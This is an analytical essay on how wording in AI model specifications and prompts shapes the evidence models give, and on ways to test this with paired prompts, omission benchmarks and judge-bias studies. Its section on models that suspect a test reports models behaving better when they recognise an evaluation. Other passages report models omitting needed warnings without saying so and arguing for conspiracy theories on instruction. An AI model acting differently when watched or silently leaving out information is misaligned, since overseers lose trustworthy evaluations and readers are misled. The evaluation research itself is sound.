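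*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". This value covers the model's statements. The effect on the reader falls under a different value, human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The supplement answer with thirty true statements might pass a narrow test of honesty, but it would clearly fail to help the user understand the evidence, and a grader who checks it only against the honesty value could miss the problem.

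Some of the new rules are much more specific. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI tells the model to distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and not to make unsupported claims about what it has stored or forgotten. OpenAI also prohibits the model from turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. These rules cover fewer cases than "be honest", but they are clearer about what counts as a violation.

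The rewrite may have changed less than you'd expect from the new headings. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. OpenAI still warns that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

### Anthropic's constitution

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to intentionally create false impressions "via technically true statements or selective framings". This describes paltering almost exactly, but it covers only what the model does on purpose, as does OpenAI's clause on omission. Anthropic also asks Claude to share relevant information by default, but accepts that some information isn't useful enough to include. The model therefore has a reason to mention the unfavourable trials and a reason to leave out the mouse experiments.

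Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions by default, but warns that this doesn't justify false balance. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly.

The honesty rules in Claude's constitution apply to its sincere assertions, so persuasive writing that a user requests doesn't count as lying. This is reasonable when the user knows the essay will argue one side, but much less reassuring when an operator asks for persuasion and the reader doesn't know. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always argued for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues instructed it to. Their experiment can't show whether the constitution was too permissive or the model failed to follow it.

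### "Truth-seeking" in US government contracts

The US government has made truth-seeking a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. President Trump set the condition in July 2025 in an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars models from manipulating their answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

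The order also tells agencies to make vendors pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles. This gives vendors a financial reason to care how officials interpret "truth".

In December 2025, the White House budget office explained what agencies should ask vendors for. The minimum was an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that broke the principles. Agencies could also ask for more, such as the results of bias tests.

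Most of these documents show how a vendor built and tested a model, not what an official would believe after reading its answers. A model could answer a question about a drug with accurate statements, acknowledge some uncertainty and still leave out the most important trial. The official could flag the omission through the reporting system only if they already knew about the trial.

The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is useful because it gives a vendor a reason not to train a model to sound certain. But the term "truth-seeking" rules out very little. xAI also described Grok as truth-seeking, in the same instructions that it later blamed for the posts about Hitler.

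### Testing a specification for conflicts

A developer can look for unclear clauses by putting models in situations where two principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as being useful to a business and being fair to its customers. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

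Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. Better evidence comes from five OpenAI models that share one specification. Where the models disagreed strongly, cases in which all five broke the specification were 5 to 13 times as common. The disagreement therefore seems to point to places where the specification conflicts with itself, doesn't cover the situation or is very hard to follow.

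The three leading models that graded answers for compliance with the Spec also had trouble with its text. Their agreement was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If capable models disagree about whether an answer breaks a rule, a reward based on one model's judgment will partly reflect how that model interprets the rule.

The researchers looked for difficult cases, so their figures don't measure how often specifications fail in ordinary use. They also tested conflicts between values in general, not epistemic instructions specifically. But their method suits such instructions well. "Be thorough" and "don't overload the reader" will conflict in many medical questions, and a developer could put the same questions to several models. If some answer in three sentences and others list thirty facts, the developer should explain which it wants before training a model on the clause.

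### Rewriting one clause

Suppose a specification contains the clause "Support claims with plenty of evidence". "Plenty" refers only to quantity, so a model can satisfy the clause with thirty statements about the supplement. The table shows five additions that target different parts of the problem.

| Addition | Possible wording | What it might break |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Give the evidence a reader needs to judge the main claims." | The model may guess wrongly what the reader needs |
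| Contrary evidence | "Include the strongest evidence against them." | A discredited claim may get as much space as a sound one |
| Room for "not known" | "If nobody knows, say so." | The model may decline questions it could have answered |
| Priority | "Follow these rules even when the task is to persuade." | The model may refuse to write a debate speech |
| Counter-example | "Do not cite two favourable trials and leave out three that found no effect." | The model may copy the example and look for missing trials everywhere |

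The request for contrary evidence needs the most care. If 19 good studies find that a vaccine is safe and one poor study finds that it isn't, a model that describes one from each side will make the question look open. OpenAI's 2025 clause on balance helps because it calls for attention in proportion to the support for each view. The condition for including evidence should also be that it would change a sensible reader's conclusion, which a single poor study usually wouldn't.

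Giving accuracy priority over persuasion also has a drawback, because it can interfere with legitimate requests for one-sided arguments. OpenAI wanted its model to write these, for instance an essay arguing that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. A student who uses such an essay to prepare for a debate knows that it argues for one side. But someone other than the requester may read the text, and participants in the British experiments did not know that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them. The rule should therefore apply unless the reader knows that the text is one-sided.

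Put together, the clause might become:

"Give the evidence a reader needs to judge the main claims, and no more. Include evidence against them if it would change a sensible reader's conclusion, and give it the weight it deserves. For example, do not cite two favourable trials and leave out three that found no effect, but do not present a settled question as open. If nobody knows the answer, say so, even if the format calls for one. These rules apply unless the reader knows that the text is written to argue for one side."

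The example warns against errors in both directions because a warning about omission alone could encourage false balance. 日本時事新聞 describes a similar design in OpenAI's 2026 Spec. In one case, a user who once asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. Simply ordering it and flatly refusing are both violations. In the approved reply, the model asks whether he means to make an exception or would rather wait.

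Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A good example for the evidence clause would therefore be a difficult case, such as a single well-run trial that contradicts four weaker ones, where it would be wrong either to omit that trial or to treat the question as evenly balanced.

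Researchers have tested three of these remedies separately, with mixed results. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that was told to inform people corrected their false beliefs. Allowing "not known" helped some of the models in Usman's test. Costello and colleagues' truth constraint removed most false claims, but people still came to believe the conspiracy theories more.

The demand for contrary evidence, the two-sided example and the combined clause are still proposals, and no wording can make a model mention a trial it never found. The combined clause is also about fourteen times as long as the original, and rewriting twenty clauses this way might backfire, given the results for fully spelled-out prompts in *What Prompts Don't Say*.

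### Rules or judgement?

Detailed rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict, and when the model breaks one, outsiders can point to it. OpenAI gave predictability as a reason for including default rules in 2025, arguing that it was impractical for the model to work everything out from broad principles each time. Rules are also easier than principles to turn into a checklist for training.

A model can follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. The rule "cite a source for every statistic" doesn't require the source to support the statistic, and a developer who adds that requirement will soon need another for outdated or unrepresentative sources. OpenAI now puts more weight on judgement because, it says, its models increasingly face situations that their instructions "don't explicitly address". In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that follows instructions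 "only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval" will fail in cases that people didn't anticipate. It also warns against the opposite error, in which a model "privately decides" what someone really wants.

That second warning also applies to evidence. A model that selects what a reader needs to know may leave out a trial on the grounds that the reader would misunderstand it. A clause that names a purpose gives the model more freedom to make such choices, and a reader can't easily tell when a choice is bad.

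Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's document still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. He adds that this difference may have grown. He also objects to sections such as "Be curious" being removed as "style guidance", because he thinks curiosity is more than a style.

The old section mostly taught a tone, though he may be right about curiosity. OpenAI described curiosity there as enjoying "the process of getting closer to the truth", but in an example about why planets orbit the sun, it marked a correct answer as a violation because the answer "responds with accuracy but detachment". The approved answer gave much the same explanation with more enthusiasm. A grader who followed these examples would reward a model for sounding curious, whether or not it looked harder for the truth.

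Broad values have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. If honesty is the only requirement in a specification, the people or models grading the answers must decide what that means, and they may reward whatever looks honest. Ryu and colleagues reduced padding much more by checking every sentence than by adding general items to a checklist, which suggests that grading matters at least as much as wording.

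Nobody has trained otherwise identical models on a detailed specification and a broad one and compared how well people understood the evidence after using them. Until someone does, a specification can reasonably set firm rules where violations are easy to identify, such as inventing a source or filling in a field without evidence. It can leave the choice of evidence to the model's judgement, guided by a stated purpose and some difficult examples, because no fixed number of studies will be right for both a sleep supplement and a vaccine.

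## Evaluations: how to detect the failure

A developer can easily test a line in a system prompt with paired prompts, but the test's value depends on which controls they include and what they score.

### Running a paired-prompt test

Suppose a company is deciding whether to tell its research assistant to "give strong evidence". The assistant summarises files of studies for people who won't read the studies. The table lists the lines the company should add to its usual request, one at a time.

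| Added line | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| "Give strong evidence" | The effect of the instruction |
| "Back up your answer with solid evidence" | Whether the effect depends on the exact words |
| "Write about 300 words" | Whether a longer answer has the same effect |
| "Use British spelling" | Whether any added line has the same effect |

The word count in the fourth row should match the length of the answers that the instruction produces. The usual request also needs a few neutral paraphrases. "Why does this supplement help?" would be a poor baseline because it suggests that the supplement helps. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and simulated robots, and found that a model could be accurate on each wording of a question and still change its answer between wordings.

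Everything else should stay the same, including the model version, its settings and the order of the studies, because even one extra sentence can affect the result. When Giannouris and colleagues removed the neutral prompt's line about using only the supplied facts in JANUS, the tendency to put favourable facts first shrank by 23% for Qwen3 8B and 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. The tendency was still significant for both models, but the first comparison may have exaggerated it.

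Models vary from run to run, so the company needs repeated samples. Suppose the share of favourable studies in an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then

one run per prompt: uncertainty in the difference = √2 × 20 ≈ 28 points

ten runs per prompt: 28 / √10 ≈ 9 points.

It is usually better to add files than runs, because ten runs on one file provide a lot of information about that file but very little about others. The company should first average the runs for each file and then compare the averages. If it tests ten files and the favourable share rises in all of them, chance is an unlikely explanation. With no real effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the probability of all ten having the same sign would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Giannouris and colleagues used a version of this test that also accounts for the size of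 each difference.

### A file of 20 studies

An invented file contains 20 studies of a treatment, of which 5 are favourable, 12 found no effect and 3 are unfavourable. The company scores two answers about the file by checking each citation, comparing the whole selection of studies with the file, and asking readers what share of the studies they think were favourable (the correct share is 25%).

| Measure | Neutral prompt | "Give strong evidence" |
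|---|---|---|
| Favourable studies cited, out of 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Studies with no effect cited, out of 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Unfavourable studies cited, out of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct citations | 100% | 100% |
| Favourable share of citations | 29% | 83% |
| Readers' estimate before the answer | 40% | 40% |
| Readers' estimate after the answer | 32% | 75% |

Every claim in both columns is accurate, but the instruction raises the favourable share by about 55 points. A model that picked six of the 20 studies at random would include all five favourable ones only about once in 2,600 attempts.

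The favourable share depends on the mix of studies in each file, which makes it awkward to average. JANUS uses a better measure for this purpose, the share of favourable facts that an answer includes minus the share of adverse ones. If the 15 other studies all count as adverse, then

neutral prompt: 2/5 − 5/15 ≈ 0.07

"give strong evidence": 5/5 − 1/15 ≈ 0.93.

A score of 0 means that the answer covers both groups equally, whatever the mix in the file.

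People who read the neutral answer became better informed. Their estimates were 15 points too high before they read it and 7 points too high afterward. The estimates of people who read the other answer also started 15 points too high, but ended 50 points too high. The company should calculate each reader's error before averaging. If the true figure is 25% and two readers say 5% and 45%, their average is exactly right, but each is wrong by 20 points.

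The share of an answer given to favourable studies doesn't always have to match their share of the file. If the five favourable studies were large and careful and the other 15 were tiny, a good summary might spend most of its length on those five. Reviewers should therefore decide which studies matter before they see any answers, because afterwards they can easily find reasons for whatever the model left out.

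### Scores for long answers

Most existing scores for long answers start from the accuracy of individual claims. FactScore (2023) was designed for biographies, while SAFE (2024) also works on other subjects. SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, discards irrelevant ones and checks the rest with a search engine. According to *MAD-Fact* (2025), SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of the 100 disagreements its developers examined.

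Because a single correct fact can earn full marks for accuracy, the developers of SAFE combined accuracy with a target number of facts, K. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision = S / T

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1@K rewards flooding until the answer reaches K true claims. With K at 20, the supplement answer with thirty true statements has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1, so it scores 1. A three-sentence answer that makes four true claims and describes the evidence fairly scores 0.33. The two answers about the 20 studies score 0.52 and 0.46 if each citation counts as one claim, so F1@K hardly distinguishes them.

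K has no natural value either. Researchers often set it to the median number of claims across the models they are testing, but Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models moved the score of identical answers by more than 0.1. Chen and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead.

VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, extracts only verifiable claims, but it gives credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues filtered these out, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general requests. They also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Because many of its rejections are wrong, an instruction that asks for unfamiliar facts may look more harmful than it is.

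Newer measures compare an answer with a list of facts it should contain. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) checks each claim against a fixed reference list rather than the web, so a true statement about mouse experiments should lower the score if it isn't on the list. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its list from documents retrieved for each question and prioritizes the important facts.

A list like this can reveal missing trials if whoever builds it has found them. But overall coverage can hide one-sidedness. In the invented example, the neutral answer covers 7 of the 20 studies (35%) and the one-sided answer covers 6 (30%). The difference becomes clear only when evaluators calculate coverage separately for each side.

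Some failures need their own measures, such as interval coverage for ranges, the number of generalised conclusions for summaries, and the Bullshit Index for claims made regardless of what the model believes.

### Benchmarks for omissions

Shi and colleagues suggest giving every factual benchmark a companion version to cover answers that are true but misleading. The companion would check whether the model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly. Several benchmarks from 2026 do something close to this.

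*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tests what models leave out when they remember that a user likes short answers. Each of the 100 scenarios has a question, some remembered facts about the user, and two or three pieces of information that the user needs. For example, someone with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and the answer should warn about carbon monoxide. The only change is one remembered line, "Prefers short, simple answers". The same design would suit requests for evidence. The table shows how many answers left out at least one necessary item.

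| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the answers with omissions gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers could still be complete, since Gemini once kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer.

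Cahyono also tried two remedies in a harder version of the test, where the model's memory held a profile of the user as anxious and fond of brevity, and the user asked it to keep things simple. The first was an instruction never to leave out information that could change the user's decision, and to say so if the answer omitted details. Unannounced omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but most of the missing information stayed missing. The share of incomplete answers fell only from 68% to 58% for Gemini, and didn't fall at all for Luna. The second remedy was to have the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, which restored more of the information in four of the five models.

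A model instructed to include whatever would change a reader's conclusion may instead admit that it left things out. The admission is better than silence, but a reader who learns that "some details are omitted" can't tell whether they are the history of a supplement or three trials in which it failed.

### Benchmarks for misleading context and framing

True information can also mislead a model, which may then mislead its reader. *MisleadQA* (2026) gives models a true statement that doesn't apply to the question but seems to support a wrong answer, much as a trial on people over 60 seems to answer a 30-year-old's question. Models chose the wrong answer even when they could separately recognise that the statement didn't apply. Adding the correct information almost removed this effect, but it did not remove the effect of a false statement that seemed to apply.

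*MisleadQA* also tested an epistemic instruction to stay faithful to the supplied context. It reduced misled answers, but mainly because models declined to answer more often, and it lowered accuracy when the correct information was available. Suppose such an instruction changes 100 answers from 60 right, 30 misled and 10 declined to 50 right, 15 misled and 35 declined. Reporting only the misled answers would show that they had halved but omit the drop in right answers. *MisleadQA* therefore recommends reporting the rates of right, misled and declined answers together.

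JANUS reports a more encouraging result, in which an added instruction reduced the effect of an institutional goal on framing. Giannouris and colleagues kept the goal in the prompt but told the models to cover all the facts and "not soften or amplify" any benefit or risk. They scored the framing of each statement as 1 if its wording favoured the goal, −1 if it worked against the goal and 0 if it was neutral, then averaged the scores. The goal alone shifted this average by 0.185 for Qwen3 8B and 0.234 for Llama 3.1 8B. With the added instruction, the shifts were 0.065 and 0.087. Qwen also put unfavourable facts slightly earlier than it did under the neutral prompt, so the instruction may have overcorrected the order.

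The test covered only two small models, and the prompt contained all the facts. But unlike "be accurate", the instruction described the specific ways a summary could go wrong, which may be why it helped.

### Judges that prefer longer answers

Developers usually have a model judge the answers because human reviewers are slow and expensive. This is risky when the instruction under test makes answers longer or more detailed, since the judge may reward the features that cause the problem.

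In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. When the judges picked a winner, they chose the longer summary 74% of the time, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. After the researchers used a word counter to make the models revise each summary until it was about a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

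Once the lengths were similar, the order of the summaries mattered more. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Letting the judge declare a tie and having it assess each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. These figures only measure how consistent a judge is, so a judge could do well and still prefer worse summaries.

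Holding response length fixed removes part of what a test of "be thorough" is supposed to measure, so a developer should run the test both with and without that control. Letting length vary shows what users would receive, while fixing it shows whether the instruction changed the content as well as the length.

Formatting can sway model judges even more than length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five models to judge pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullet points and other markup. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged a sample of the pairs preferred the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average.

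The judges' preference for length varied more. Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. The best remedy combined a scoring guide, step-by-step reasoning and two runs with the order swapped. It raised Claude's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%. All five judges are now old models, so a developer should measure the bias of its own judge instead of relying on these numbers. Removing formatting before judging would also be an easy precaution.

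### Judges that miss what isn't there

LLM judges are especially bad at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of notes from medical consultations, removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. They then measured how often a judge with access to the transcript scored the flawed copy below the original, where chance would give 50%. Eight judge designs did so for 79% to 94% of the added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of the omissions.

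Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically didn't solve the problem. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note, but they still missed well over half of the notes with omissions. A single prompt that did both steps flagged 36.9% of these notes and raised false alarms on 6.2% of complete ones. A system that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms.

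*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in a benchmark where a model would give a doctor a schedule for reducing a drug dose but withhold it from a patient. In 86.6% of the cases where a structured evaluation found harm from an omission, the main judge found none.

A test with a known file of studies is easier to grade because the list already exists. The company can ask the judge 20 narrow questions, such as "Does the answer report the result of study 14?", and calculate each side's coverage from the replies, so the judge never has to decide whether anything is missing.

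The evaluation also shouldn't require a judge to decide which side is right. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges claims with evidence on both sides and let them answer "conflicting". Four recent models still chose one side for 21.3% to 48.0% of 150 such claims, although the prompt told them not to. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three judges rejected the claim with an average confidence of 0.96.

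When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. So they often read the evidence correctly but still gave the wrong verdict. The original dataset's "conflicting" labels may be unreliable, since Xu did not complete an independent check of them.

### Benchmarks that reward the style of a true answer

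A model can sometimes pass a truthfulness test by recognising what a true answer looks like. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) audited TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark of common misconceptions. In the benchmark's current version, a model chooses between a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. The researchers trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, including the number of words, hedges and negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

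Negation was the most useful clue. Without the count of negative words, accuracy fell to 62.5%. This makes sense for a test about misconceptions, because the true answer often begins with something like "No, there is no evidence". An instruction such as "be careful and sceptical" could therefore raise a model's score by making it prefer cautious, negative answers, even if the model was no better at telling what is true.

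The problem varied widely across thirteen other benchmarks. In HaluEval QA, made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, so length alone was nearly enough to tell them apart. BoolQ and PIQA showed almost no such pattern.

The researchers removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. This left 476 of the 790 pairs in TruthfulQA, on which the classifier's accuracy was only 52.2%. The rankings of 14 models on the full and reduced versions correlated at 0.915, so the shorter test still ranks models similarly. The researchers also wrote new questions whose false answers had the style of true ones. On these, a classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B was right 26.7% of the time after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the reduced one, so removing the pairs helped, but the classifier still did slightly worse than guessing.

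The same audit is worth running on the answer key for a test of an epistemic instruction. If the misleading answers are all long and the good ones all short, a judge could score perfectly by preferring short answers. The set should include some short misleading answers and some long good ones.

### Models that suspect a test

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Shi and colleagues cite 2025 research by Fan and colleagues in which leading models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation, and reasoning models recognised evaluations 16% more often.

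A paired test partly corrects for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because suspicion that improves both answers equally doesn't change the difference between them. This correction fails if one prompt looks more like a test than the other, and a line such as "do not omit unfavourable evidence" might itself make a model suspicious. A model might also be so careful throughout the test that the instruction seems harmless, and then behave differently with real users.

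As a precaution, developers could use real questions from past conversations, with the users' permission, and put the instruction where it would normally appear in the system prompt. If they can read the model's reasoning, they can also compare runs that mention a test with runs that don't. Neither method is conclusive, since a model may respond as if it is being tested without mentioning a test in its reasoning.

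### Paying for human readers

Only people can show what people learn from an answer, but a reliable test needs quite a lot of them. Suppose that readers' errors have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / d².

Detecting a 10-point difference takes 98 readers per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 392. Testing five versions of a prompt for a 5-point difference would therefore take nearly 2,000 readers, even with only one file. Each reader should see only one version, because someone who has already read the neutral answer knows about the missing studies.

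A developer can reduce the amount people have to read by scoring all the answers automatically and showing people only a sample. The two annotators in JANUS read only 50 pairs of summaries. They judged which summary was too favourable, and also which was more likely to make someone act. They picked the goal-driven one in 80% of judgements on the pairs with the highest distortion scores and 50% on those with the lowest. Asking both questions matters because an honest summary can also be persuasive.

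The best tests also check what readers do, as Liang and colleagues did in their shopping scenarios. To test the company's research assistant, evaluators could ask readers whether they would choose the treatment, then compare their answers with those of people who had seen all 20 studies.

### What developers could publish

Such figures would fit naturally in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. OpenAI already uses test conversations to check models against its Model Spec clause by clause. These measure whether a model complies with a clause, but not how the clause changes its answers.

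To show that, OpenAI would also have to report what the answers look like without the clause. This is simple for instructions that users can type themselves. A developer could take ten common ones, such as "be thorough" and "give exact figures", and report how each changes the number of claims, their accuracy, the coverage of each side and the errors a sample of readers make. The developer would need to repeat the tests for each new model, since the same instruction made Claude's summaries of research more careful and DeepSeek's much less careful.
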